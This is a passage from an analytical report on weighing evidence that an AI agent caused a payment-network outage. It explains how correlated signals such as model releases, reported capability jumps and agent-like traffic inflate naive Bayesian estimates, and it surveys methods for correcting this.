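However, this path is too slow to affect R much. Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners in April, but Microsoft's count was still 206 in June and peaked in October. Microsoft also publishes its main update on the second Tuesday of each month, whatever AI companies do that week. In the payment case, 20% of the failures that agents didn't cause involve AI indirectly. Even if a release preceded every one of these by less than a week, the chance of R without direct causation would rise only from 40% to 52%, and R's ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5.

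The larger effect is on the prior. The patch path predicts that outages will become more common after models improve, even without rogue agents. The agents that search for flaws also account for some of T.

### Traffic that the failure itself produces

If every terminal and app retries a failed payment three times, a complete stoppage quadruples the number of requests. If the devices all wait the same few seconds before retrying, the requests also arrive in regular bursts, unlike requests from people shopping. Real agents that can't complete a purchase may add more requests by reloading the page or trying another shop.

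After a failover, the backup site's monitors compare the redirected traffic with the site's normal mornings, when almost nothing happens, so nearly all of it looks unusual. The detector may also break with the other systems, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025.

Lester gives a measured example from around September 5, 2025, when many web requests by OpenAI's search tool reportedly came back empty. The fault was apparently at OpenAI, not at the sites its bots visited. Akamai saw traffic from the search indexer drop sharply and then spike above its earlier level.

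These mechanisms weaken T as evidence by making it common in failures of every kind, but they don't connect it to R or C. If the failure alone produced agent-like traffic 30% of the time, T would appear in 72% of agent-caused failures and 40% of other failures. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.8.

The requirement that T start before the failure removes most of this problem, as long as the investigator correctly identifies when the failure began. A network may slow down for half an hour before terminals begin to reject cards, and apps will be retrying throughout. The investigator therefore has to date the failure from the first errors in the network's logs, which may be well before the first complaint.

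Responding to an alarm can also do damage. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* describes how an advertising monitor flagged visits to the magazine Salon as invalid traffic because of a spike in visits by AI assistants, and one advertiser withdrew all its spending. If a payment operator responded to a similar alarm by blocking traffic and accidentally blocked its own terminals, T would come before the failure even though the agents had done nothing wrong.

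### Finding what people look for

After a release, investigators are more likely to suspect AI and to search the logs for signs of it. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the same tendency in WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?*. He says that people tend to tie separate events together, and that warnings of doom from the AI community made the November outages feel like an attack.

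Suppose that agent-like traffic appears in the logs before 25% of ordinary failures, but investigators notice it only if they look closely. They look closely 90% of the time after a recent release and 40% of the time otherwise. They will then report T in 22.5% of ordinary failures with R and in 10% of those without it. The overall rate is 15%, as in the payment case, but investigators report T more than twice as often after a release, even though the traffic is unrelated to releases.

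The same habit exaggerates T's ratio. Suppose the traffic is in the logs before 75% of agent-caused failures. Releases precede 80% of those failures, so investigators look closely 80% of the time and report T in 60% of the failures, as in the payment case. T still seems to have a ratio of 4, but the traffic is only three times as common in the logs when an agent is the cause (75% against 25%). The rest of the ratio comes from people searching harder after a release, so multiplying by both R and T counts part of R twice.

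C has a milder version of this problem. A reporter covering an outage may look up the latest benchmark results and call them a jump, though nobody had done so the week before. Searching the logs equally thoroughly after every failure, whether or not there was a release, would fix the problem for T. For C, the investigator can avoid it by counting only reports published before the failure.

### Shared trends

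Two signals can also occur together because both became more common over time. Releases were more frequent in the autumn of 2026 than in early spring, agent traffic grew a great deal, and developers disclosed more incidents, though many of those had happened months earlier.

For example, suppose ordinary payment failures come from two periods, with equal numbers in each. In the earlier period, R precedes 20% of them and T precedes 5%. In the later period, the figures are 60% and 25%. R and T are independent within each period, so 1% of the earlier failures and 15% of the later ones follow both signals.

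If we combine the periods, R precedes 40% of failures and T precedes 15%, as in the payment case. But both precede 8%, more than the 6% (40% × 15%) we would expect if they were independent. T appears in 20% of the failures with R and 12% of those without. This association disappears when we compare failures from the same period.

Taking out the trend also changes the separate ratios. An investigator who knows that the failure happened in the later period should use that period's frequencies, which limit R's ratio to 1.7 and T's to 4. With the combined frequencies, the limits would be 2.5 and 6.7.

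Real data show the same effect. The table compares agent requests on HUMAN Security's network with the number of flaws Microsoft fixed each month. The Microsoft figures come from Harper's *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*, Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine.

| Month in 2026 | Agent requests (June = 100) | Change | Microsoft fixes | Change |
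|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | | 206 | |
| July | 96 | −4% | 570 | +177% |
| August | 122 | +27% | 400 | −30% |
| September | 376 | +208% | 974 | +144% |
| October | 977 | +160% | 1,411 | +45% |

The correlation between the two monthly totals is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. This doesn't by itself show that agents were driving the fixes, or the reverse, because a shared trend can also produce a high correlation. We can remove the trend by correlating the monthly changes instead, using logarithms so that steady percentage growth adds the same amount every month. The correlation then falls to 0.13. In July, for instance, fixes nearly tripled while agent traffic fell slightly.

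Four monthly changes are too few to show that the two series are unrelated. Removing a trend can also hide a real effect that takes months to appear, as any effect of stronger models on patches would. But the correlation of 0.93 came mostly from both series growing, and almost any other series that grew quickly in 2026 would have produced a similar one.

The calendar can have the same effect within a year. The four frontier releases that PPC Land mentions came between November 17 and December 11, 2025, a period that included Black Friday. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, called that shopping week the first "agentic" one. Payment networks also carry unusually heavy loads then, so R, T and the failure all become more likely at once. The fairest comparison for a payment outage in late November is with other late Novembers, but there have been only two since AI agents began shopping in large numbers.

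## How multiplying the ratios overstates the case

In the payment case, multiplying the separate ratios for the release (R), the reported jump (C) and the agent-like traffic (T) gives a 44% chance that an AI agent stopped the network. Allowing for the dependence between these signals lowers it to 18%. The traffic alone gives 17%, so the release and the reported jump together add only one percentage point.

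The 18% depends on some further stipulated numbers, which set how often the signals occur together.

| Signal | Chance with direct AI causation | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| R | 80% | 40% |
| C, if there was a release | 80% | 75% |
| C, if there was no release | 20% | 10% |
| T, if there was a release | 60% | 30% |
| T, if there was no release | 60% | 5% |

These figures agree with the separate ones used so far. For example, releases precede 40% of ordinary failures (those that no agent caused), so C precedes 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 10% = 36% of them. T is six times as common before an ordinary failure if there was a release, because new models bring harmless agents and closer searches of the logs. If an agent did break the network, we assume monitors are equally likely to see its traffic with or without a release. We also assume that C and T are independent once we know whether there was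 a release and whether an agent caused the failure.

### Allowing for the signals already counted

The chance that several things happen together is the chance of one, times the chance of the next given that one, and so on. If D stands for direct AI causation and the vertical bar means "given", then

P(R, C, T | D) = P(R | D) × P(C | R, D) × P(T | R, C, D)

The same holds for ordinary failures, with "not D" in place of D. Dividing one equation by the other gives the rule for the joint likelihood ratio introduced earlier.

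Naive multiplication replaces P(C | R, D) with P(C | D) and P(T | R, C, D) with P(T | D), and makes the same replacements in the probabilities for ordinary failures. Renooij (2016) describes the error this way in *Evidence Evaluation*. R's ratio stays the same because R is the first signal.

| | Naive ratio | Ratio given the signals above it |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.80/0.40 = 2 | 0.80/0.40 = 2 |
| C | 0.68/0.36 = 1.9 | 0.80/0.75 = 1.07 |
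| T | 0.60/0.15 = 4 | 0.60/0.30 = 2 |
| All three | 15.1 | 0.384/0.09 = 4.27 |
| Probability of direct causation | 44% | 18% |

C loses nearly all its value because most releases come with a reported jump, whatever caused the failure. T loses half its ratio because agent-like traffic is twice as common after a release as on average.

Counting cases gives the same result. Of 10,000 payment failures, agents caused 500, and all three signals precede 192 of those (38.4%). All three also precede 855 of the other 9,500 (9%). Agents therefore caused 192 of the 1,047 failures with all three signals, or 18%. Multiplying the ratios naively gives 44%, mostly because it counts only about 205 of the 855 false alarms and misses the other 650.

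The joint ratio is the same in any order, but each signal's share of it depends on the order. If we count T first, it keeps its full ratio of 4. R then has a ratio of exactly 1, because releases precede 80% of agent-caused failures and also 80% of the ordinary failures that had agent-like traffic. The release therefore makes no fixed contribution to the case, since it doubles the odds for someone who knows nothing else but leaves them unchanged for someone who has already seen the traffic.

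C and T would be a problem even without R in the list. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on getting reliable probabilities from language models, derives how far a shared hidden cause pushes two signals together. Applied here, the chance that C and T both precede an ordinary failure exceeds the naive product by

P(R) × P(no R) × (rise in C after a release) × (rise in T after a release)

which is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.9 percentage points. C and T therefore both precede 9.3% of ordinary failures instead of 5.4%. An investigator who had never heard of the release would still overstate the case by multiplying C and T.

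### From three signals to a hundred

The overstatement grows with the number of signals. To see how fast, suppose each signal is a numerical reading, such as the volume of odd traffic at one of the network's sites. The readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 before ordinary failures and d before agent-caused ones. Any two readings have correlation ρ, whatever caused the failure.

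For a single reading x, dividing the height of one bell curve by the height of the other and taking the logarithm gives

log ratio = d × (x − d/2)

Naive multiplication adds these up. With n readings whose average is m, the total is n × d × (m − d/2).

The correct calculation needs only the average, because the differences between readings follow the same distribution whether or not an agent was to blame. If the average has variance v, its log ratio is d × (m − d/2) / v. Independent readings would make v equal to 1/n, which gives the naive total. With correlation, v is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, so

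joint log ratio = naive log ratio / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten signals with a ratio of 2 each have a naive product of 1,024. If ρ is 0.3, we divide its logarithm by 3.7, and the joint ratio is about 6.5. With the 5% prior, the naive product gives a 98% chance of direct causation, and the joint ratio gives a 26% chance.

Dividing the number of signals by the same factor gives n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], the effective number of signals. Here it is 10/3.7, or 2.7, and 2 to the power of 2.7 is again 6.5. The table shows the joint ratio for other cases, still with a ratio of 2 for each signal.

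| Number of signals | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 578 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1,024 | 10.1 | 3.2 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, because averaging more readings removes the noise specific to each one but not the noise they share. At ρ = 0.3, any number of such signals counts for at most 3.3 independent ones and can't raise the 5% prior above 35%.

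Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for a decision maker who consults several experts, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) gives Clemen and Winkler's result as the formula above, with experts in place of signals.

The formula is less exact for the payment case, because R, C and T are yes-or-no signals with unequal ratios and unequal links between them. But we can still compare logarithms. The log of 4.27 is 53% of the log of 15.1, so the three signals together provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent signals of average strength.

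Real correlations are often well above 0.3. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at Time magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, which would make the 13 equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. For economic models, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. These are correlations between forecasts, but the formula needs the correlation between the forecasters' errors. That could be lower, because accurate forecasters agree partly because they are all right.

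Research on AI models that grade other models' work has measured how correlated their errors are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is odds of about 10 to 1. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time, or about 10,000 to 1.

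Newer and better models don't necessarily fix this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The models came from three different companies and each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. If all three give an investigator the same answer about whether an agent caused the payment outage, that may be little more evidence than one model's answer.

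Hossain and colleagues also warn against relying on the average correlation. When a few judges share a blind spot the others lack, the measured average can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. The equal-correlation formula doesn't capture this because it assumes that every pair is equally correlated.

### When dependence makes the evidence stronger

Dependence can also make the naive product too small. Suppose the operator compares traffic on the payment network with traffic on a similar network that kept running. The reading on the payment network has a mean of 0 before ordinary failures and 1 before agent-caused ones. The reading on the other network has a mean of 0 either way, so its ratio is always 1 and by itself it is no evidence about why the payments stopped. But the same harmless agents visit both networks, so the two readings have a correlation of 0.8.

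The second network works as a control. Subtracting 0.8 times its reading from the payment network's reading removes most of the shared background and lowers the variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The squared separation between the hypotheses (the squared distance between their means, divided by the variance) rises from 1 to 1/0.36, or about 2.78.

Suppose the payment network's reading is 2, which has a ratio of 4.5 on its own. If the control network reads 0, the joint ratio is 65, because the background was quiet and the payment network's activity was unusual. If the control also reads 2, the joint ratio is 0.76, which is slight evidence against an agent. Naive multiplication gives 4.5 in both cases.

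The result depends on how strongly the second reading responds to the hypothesis. If the two means shift by a and b when an agent is to blame, the squared separation is

(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

Naive multiplication assumes it is a² + b². With a = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the two compare as follows.

| Shift in the second reading (b) | Naive squared separation | Actual squared separation |
|---|---|---|
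| 0 | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

The second reading adds no evidence when it shifts by 0.8, because the first reading and the correlation already predict that shift. It is most useful here when it doesn't shift at all. A monitor on an unaffected network can therefore add more evidence than another monitor on the broken one.

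This separation is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) use that distance in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* to explain Clemen and Winkler's result, and they show that the formula gives bizarre results when the errors are so correlated that they are nearly redundant. In the control example, a correlation of 0.95 would give a squared distance of 10, and a correlation of 0.99 would give 50. A few mornings of logs are too little data to tell those two correlations apart reliably, so a huge ratio from a near-perfect control deserves suspicion.

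The payment case has its own example of dependence that strengthens the evidence. The table gives the ratio and the resulting probability of direct causation for every combination of R, C and T, assuming the investigator also counts the signals that didn't appear.

| Signals seen | Naive ratio | Joint ratio | Naive probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, C and T | 15.1 | 4.3 | 44% | 18% |
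| R and T | 4.0 | 3.2 | 17% | 14% |
| C and T | 2.5 | 8.0 | 12% | 30% |
| T only | 0.67 | 3.6 | 3% | 16% |
| R and C | 1.8 | 1.2 | 9% | 6% |
| R only | 0.47 | 0.91 | 2% | 5% |
| C only | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2% | 1% |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The case for an agent is strongest when agent-like traffic and a reported jump occur in a week without a release. A release offers an innocent explanation for the traffic, and harmless traffic of this kind is rare without a release. Naive multiplication instead makes this case weaker than the same signals in a release week, because it divides the odds by 3 for the missing release and still gives T its usual ratio of 4.

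The ratio of 8.0 depends heavily on the assumption that agent-like traffic precedes only 5% of ordinary failures when there was no release. If the true figure were 10%, the ratio would be 4.0. This combination would also precede only about 40 of 10,000 failures, so an operator would struggle to check the number against real cases.

### How large the error can be

Renooij looked for a limit on the error in a likelihood, the probability of all the evidence under one hypothesis. For R and C in ordinary failures, the true likelihood exceeds the naive one by

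P(R) × P(no R) × [P(C | R) − P(C | no R)]

R and C both precede 30% of ordinary failures, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 14.4%. The error is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.156. The product of the first two factors is at most 1/4, reached when R has a 50% chance, and the third factor, a difference between two probabilities, can't exceed 1. The error for two dependent pieces of evidence is therefore at most 1/4.

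Even within this bound, a small error in a likelihood can cause a large error in the ratio. Naive multiplication puts the probability of seeing all three signals at 33% instead of 38% for agent-caused failures, and at 2.2% instead of 9% for ordinary ones. These errors are similar in size, about 6 and 7 percentage points, but correcting them multiplies the numerator of the ratio by only 1.2 and the denominator by 4.2. *On the errors introduced by the naive Bayes independence assumption*, a student thesis from Utrecht University, proves that the error in the posterior has no bound other than being less than 1.

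To study more than two dependent pieces of evidence, Renooij randomly generated 10,000 models, 1,000 for each of ten patterns of dependence among two, three or four pieces. The largest error in a likelihood was 0.30, and the average error for each pattern was between 0.02 and 0.06. When every piece depended on every other, the average error was 0.057 with two pieces and 0.037 with four.

That fall is misleading too, because the average likelihood of a combination shrinks as signals are added. Two yes-or-no signals have four possible combinations, with an average likelihood of 0.25, while four signals have 16, with an average of 0.0625. As a share of those averages, the typical error rose from 23% to 59%. Renooij also notes that the random models left out extreme distributions and the consistent directions of influence common in practice. In the payment case, a release makes both C and T more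 common in ordinary failures, so the errors there are all in the same direction.

Renooij shows that the error from neglecting a dependence in the numerator can also cancel the error from neglecting one in the denominator. *When Is the Naive Bayes Approximation Not so Naive?* (Stephens, Huerta and Linares, 2018) develops measures of when such errors cancel and when they add up. In the payment case they cancel only slightly, because dependence raises the numerator by a factor of 1.2 and the denominator by a factor of 4.2. They could not have cancelled completely, because T precedes only 60% of agent-caused failures. All three signals together can't precede more than that, so the numerator could have grown by a factor of 1.8 at most.

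Small errors in the separate ratios can also build up quickly when the ratios are multiplied, as the blog post *Multiplication of Learned Probabilities is Dangerous* points out. If the ratios for R and C were both about 1.4 instead of 2 and 1.9, the naive product would be 7.9 instead of 15.1, before any correction for dependence.

### Why naive Bayes works as a classifier

Computer scientists can reasonably object that naive multiplication often works well even when the evidence is plainly dependent. They have used it for decades, under the name naive Bayes, to sort emails, medical cases and much else into categories. Hand and Yu reviewed many such applications in their 2001 paper *Idiot's Bayes – not so stupid after all*.

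Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, compared naive Bayes with three more sophisticated methods on 28 data sets. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, while the others scored between 76.2% and 77.6%. It did so even though the evidence in many of the data sets was strongly dependent, and the strength of that dependence predicted almost nothing about how naive Bayes compared with the other methods.

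They explain that a classifier only has to rank the right category first. In one of their examples, the true probabilities of two categories are 51% and 49%, and naive Bayes estimates 99% and 1%. Those estimates are very inaccurate, but naive Bayes still picks the more probable category.

They also worked through a case in which naive Bayes counts one piece of evidence twice. Two categories start out equally probable. The first piece of evidence alone would make the first category 80% probable, and a second, independent piece may point the other way. The correct method picks the first category if the second piece alone would make it more than 20% probable. Naive Bayes counts the first piece twice, so it picks the first category if that probability is more than 6%. The two methods therefore disagree only when it is between 6% and 20%. Over all possible strengths of the two pieces, they disagree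 about 10% of the time.

Kuncheva and Hoare (2008), in *Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features*, note that naive Bayes can make the best possible choices both when the pieces of evidence are fully independent and when they are all copies of one another. Copies favor the same choice as the original, so counting them inflates the confidence without changing the choice.

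But this depends on the categories starting out about equally probable. With prior odds of 1 to 19, counting T once or twice leaves direct causation less likely than not. Counting it three times raises the odds to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%, without any new evidence.

Dependence can also lead naive Bayes to the wrong answer. *BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to diagnose 30 types of cancer from up to 26 views of the same tissue slide. The model that described the views often repeated the same misreading, and naive Bayes counted each repeat as new evidence, so its accuracy was only 36%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the paper's method limited the views' combined contribution. Across the paper's five tasks, the average confidence of naive Bayes was between 89% and 99%.

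In the payment case, naive Bayes classifies failures as accurately as the correct calculation. Both methods put the probability that an agent caused the failure below 50% for every combination in the table, so both always classify the failure as not caused by an agent. This is right 95% of the time, because agents cause only 5% of the failures. But that accuracy doesn't help an investigator decide which failures to examine more closely and how much to spend doing so.

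Naive Bayes doesn't rank the failures correctly either. It puts failures with all three signals well ahead of the rest, but those with a reported jump and agent-like traffic but no release are more likely to involve an agent. It also ranks failures with only a release and a reported jump above those with only agent-like traffic, even though the traffic-only failures are more than twice as likely to involve an agent.

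Some decisions depend on the probability itself. Suppose the operator could block every outside agent for a day at a cost of $3 million, and that doing so would save $10 million if an agent were responsible. Blocking is worthwhile only if the probability that an agent was responsible is above 30%, so the operator should block the agents at 44% but not at 18%.

Developers of classifiers often correct overconfident probabilities afterwards. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization (2026)* adds this correction to naive Bayes, using patients whose outcomes are already known. An investigator of payment failures can't do the same without a record showing which past failures agents caused.

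## Modelling the dependence, and bounding it when it is unknown

The 18% chance that an agent stopped the payment network depends on ten assumed probabilities for the signals, plus a prior. An investigator with fewer numbers can still allow for the dependence, but the answer becomes vaguer or less reliable. The table lists the methods from most to least demanding.

| Method | What the investigator has to supply | Result for the payment case |
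|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 17 probabilities | 18% chance of direct causation |
| Grouping | A prior and two probabilities for all the signals together | 18% |
| Shrinking | A prior, the separate ratios and one correlation | 17% to 22% |
| Bounds | A prior and the separate probabilities | 3% to 100% |
| Averaging | The separate ratios | An average ratio of 2.6, which gives no posterior |

Forensic scientists also use calibration, which takes the numbers from past cases with known answers.

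### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events directly affect the probability of others, and each event has a table of probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalizing the method. The report gives the example of a cyberattack in stages, where a later stage can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Simpler risk models often miss such links because they treat events as independent or only weakly correlated.

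The diagram for the payment case has four nodes: the cause of the failure, the release (R), the reported jump (C) and the agent-like traffic (T). Arrows run from the cause to each signal, and from R to C and T. We draw no arrow between C and T because we assume they are independent once we know the cause and whether there was a release.

The arrow from the cause to R means only that releases are more common before failures that agents cause, not that the failure brought about a release several days earlier. We could reverse the arrow without changing the final answer. The table would then give the chance of direct causation after a release (9.5%) and without one (1.7%).

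So far the cause has had two values, direct AI causation and everything else. In *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, a paper on legal proof, Lazic (2026) says that the defense should offer a substantive explanation instead of just asserting "not guilty". "Everything else" isn't a substantive explanation either, so the table splits it into indirect AI involvement and no AI role.

| | Direct AI causation | Indirect AI involvement | No AI role |
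|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| R | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| C, if there was a release | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| C, if there was no release | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| T, if there was a release | 60% | 90% | 23.3% |
| T, if there was no release | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| R, C and T together | 38.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Posterior | 18.3% | 24.5% | 57.2% |

The last two columns differ only in how often T follows a release. The 90% reflects the path described earlier from stronger models to broken patches, in which agents searching for flaws also produce traffic. The averages of the two columns, weighted by their priors, match the figures used before for all failures that no agent caused, including the 9% for the three signals together.

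To get the posteriors, we multiply each prior by the chance of seeing all three signals, which gives 0.0192, 0.0257 and 0.0599, and divide each by their sum. The chance of direct causation is still 18%, but indirect involvement is now more probable than direct causation.

The signals slightly favor direct causation over indirect involvement, by 38.4% to 27%, or a ratio of 1.4. Indirect involvement is still more probable overall because its prior was nearly twice as high. Both hypotheses gained probability, while "no AI role" fell from 85.5% to 57%.

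We deliberately give indirect involvement a prior of 9.5% here, lower than the 19% in the first example in the background section. If we used 19% and kept the 27% and the overall 9%, indirect involvement would have a posterior of 49%, and direct causation would stay at 18%.

The order of the two AI hypotheses also depends on the 90% in the table. If this figure were 60%, the same as for direct causation, the probability of indirect involvement would fall to 18% and that of direct causation would rise to 20%. The order switches when the figure is about 67%, and no operator could measure it precisely enough to be sure which side of 67% it's on. The probability of direct causation is much less sensitive to this figure.

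Splitting the alternative also helps an investigator decide what to look for next, because one entry in a maintenance log can be more informative than all three timing signals together. Suppose engineers installed an emergency patch overnight, and such patches precede 90% of failures with indirect involvement and 5% of the others. If the patch is independent of the signals given the cause, finding it raises the probability of indirect involvement to 85% and lowers the probability of direct causation to 4%.

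The diagram also works when information is missing. If the operator lost its traffic logs, we leave T out of the multiplication, and R and C together give a 10% chance of direct causation. If the logs exist and show no unusual traffic, the chance is 6%.

### Filling in the tables

The tables require 17 numbers: two priors (the third follows from them) and five probabilities for each of the three causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly because they can combine data with experts' judgment, but it notes that people working on AI risk have barely explored them. An investigator is therefore unlikely to find suitable existing tables.

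*Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) recommends interviewing experts one at a time and asking one plainly worded question for each probability. It also recommends limiting each conditional probability to one condition, because conditional probabilities confuse people who aren't statisticians. T's table breaks this rule because each entry has two conditions, the cause of the failure and whether there was a release.

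*Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks* (2023) deals with the closely related problem of telling deliberate attacks from accidental technical failures, with an example from water management. Experts mark their answers on a scale labeled with both numbers and words. The paper also uses the DeMorgan model, a formula that fills in a probability table from one number per influence instead of one per combination of influences.

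The operator can fill in the "no AI role" column without much of the questioning. Failures in that column have nothing to do with release dates, so the operator can get the chance of T by counting ordinary mornings. The maintenance paper also treats operating experience as more reliable than opinion, especially for conditional probabilities.

A few weeks of logs can be combined with the experts' estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes using the expert's belief as a prior and updating it with whatever data exist. For example, suppose the experts' estimate of 23.3% for T after a release deserves as much weight as 30 observed mornings, 7 of them with unusual traffic. If the logs then show unusual traffic on 14 of 30 actual mornings in release weeks, the combined estimate is 21 of 60, or 35%, and the chance of direct causation falls from 18% to 14%.

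For direct causation there is nothing to count, so its column remains guesswork.

The number of entries also grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no signals, a complete table of their combinations needs 1,023 probabilities for each cause. If nine of the signals depend only on the release and the cause, 19 probabilities per cause are enough. But each extra arrow adds entries, and if every signal depends on all the earlier ones, the total is 1,023 again. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* mentions this problem and the growing amount of computation required.

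### When nobody knows how the alternative splits

An investigator may be able to estimate the chance of the signals under each cause but not know how the 95% divides between indirect involvement and no AI role. Halpern and Pucella (2014) study this problem with coins in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*. Alice has two coins, one with two heads and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. Bob has a fair coin. Someone tosses one of the three, and it lands heads.

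One way to measure how strongly this points to Alice is to divide each coin's chance of heads by the total for all the coins. Alice's two coins get 4/9 and 3/9, which add up to 7/9. If Alice had only the two-headed coin, the same method would give 2/3. The evidence against Alice is apparently stronger when her coin might be a weaker one than when it is certain to be two-headed, which can't be right.

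Halpern and Pucella instead calculate the result for each possibility and report the range. Heads is twice as likely if Alice tossed the coin than if Bob did, provided Alice used the two-headed coin, and 1.5 times as likely if she used her other coin. In the payment case, the likelihood ratio for direct causation is 1.4 if every other failure involves AI indirectly, and 5.5 if none does. With the 5% prior, the probability of direct causation is therefore between 7% and 22%.

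### Grouping signals that share a cause

An investigator can treat all the signals with a common cause as one piece of evidence instead of building a diagram. Lazic points out that probability theory does not require a separate ratio for each item, and that people can assess dependent items jointly or in groups.

To decide which signals to group with the launch, the investigator can imagine that the developer had cancelled it and include any signal that would probably have disappeared along with it. In the payment case, the headline about a jump and much of the harmless agent traffic would have disappeared, so all three signals form one group. The investigator then estimates how often the whole group precedes failures that agents cause and how often it precedes other failures. If these estimates are 38.4% and 9%, the joint ratio is 4.3 and the probability is 18%, as before.

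Counting can again supply some of this. The share of ordinary mornings with all three signals estimates the 7% for failures with no AI role, without any need to model the dependence. A year has about 250 weekday mornings, but one release affects every morning for a week, so they are equivalent to roughly 50 independent observations. With that few, an observed 7% is compatible with a true figure from about 3% to 17%, so the ratio for direct causation against no AI role could be from about 2 to 15.

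Grouping too few signals leaves some double counting in place. Grouping only R and C, for example, ignores the fact that a release also makes the traffic (T) more common. The joint ratio for R and C is 0.64/0.30, or about 2.1, and multiplying it by T's separate ratio of 4 gives 8.5 and a probability of 31%.

A cruder option is to keep only the strongest signal in the group. T alone gives 17%, which is very close to the right answer, but this is partly luck. An investigator who ignored the control network in the earlier example could have been badly misled.

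A group's ratio is also hard to revise. If the "release" turns out to be a minor update that doesn't count, dividing 4.3 by R's ratio of 2 would make the case look weaker, but the correct ratio for C and T without a release is 8.0. The investigator would have to estimate the group's ratio from scratch.

### Shrinking the product

An investigator with only the separate ratios and a rough idea of their correlation can raise the naive product to a power below 1:

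adjusted ratio = (naive product)^(1 / [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Here n is the number of signals and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With three signals and a ρ of 0.3, the power is 1/1.6, which reduces the naive ratio of 15.1 to 5.5 and gives a 22% chance of direct causation. With a ρ of 0.5, the power is 1/2, the ratio is 3.9, and the chance is 17%.

The formula is exact for the bell-curve readings discussed earlier, which all shift equally and have the same correlation under both hypotheses. It is also correct for independent signals of any kind, where ρ is 0 and there is no shrinkage, and for identical copies of one signal, where ρ is 1 and the result is that signal's own ratio.

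R, C and T meet none of these conditions. Before failures that no agent caused, the correlation is 0.66 between R and C, 0.34 between R and T, and 0.23 between C and T. Their average is 0.41, which gives a ratio of 4.4, close to the correct 4.3. But before failures that agents caused, the average correlation is only 0.17, which would give a ratio of 7.6 and a probability of 29%. The formula takes only one correlation and provides no way to choose between the two averages.

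Shrinking also treats strong and weak signals alike. As ρ approaches 1, the adjusted ratio for the payment case falls to 2.5, although T alone has a ratio of 4. An older rule from Chang and Kashyap (2013), in *Evidence Combination and Reasoning and Its Applications to Real-World Problem Solving*, also has a parameter for dependence, but at full dependence it keeps the stronger of two pieces of evidence instead of averaging them.

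In Chang and Kashyap's example, at least 70% of the soft berries in an area are good to eat, and at least 60% of the red ones are. Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining degrees of belief, assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent and gives a probability of at least 88% that a soft red berry is good. But most soft berries are red and most red ones are soft, so the evidence overlaps. Chang and Kashyap's rule takes this into account and gives at least 71%.

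Neither rule can correct the result when dependence reverses the direction of the evidence. When T appears without R or C, the naive product is 0.67, which counts slightly against an agent, but the correct ratio is 3.6 in favor of one. Shrinking can move the product closer to 1 but not past it.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Even without a rough estimate of the correlation, the separate probabilities limit how often all three signals can occur together. Of the failures that agents cause, 20% lack R, 32% lack C and 40% lack T. Even if these groups never overlap, they cover only 92% of the failures, so at least 8% have all three signals. The upper limit is 60%, because all three can't occur together more often than T does. For the other failures, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of 15%.

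The joint ratio can therefore be as low as 0.08/0.15, or 0.53, and has no upper limit. Each signal favors direct causation on its own, but the three together could nearly halve its odds or prove it, so the separate ratios don't determine even the direction of the update.

Modest extra knowledge narrows the range a great deal.

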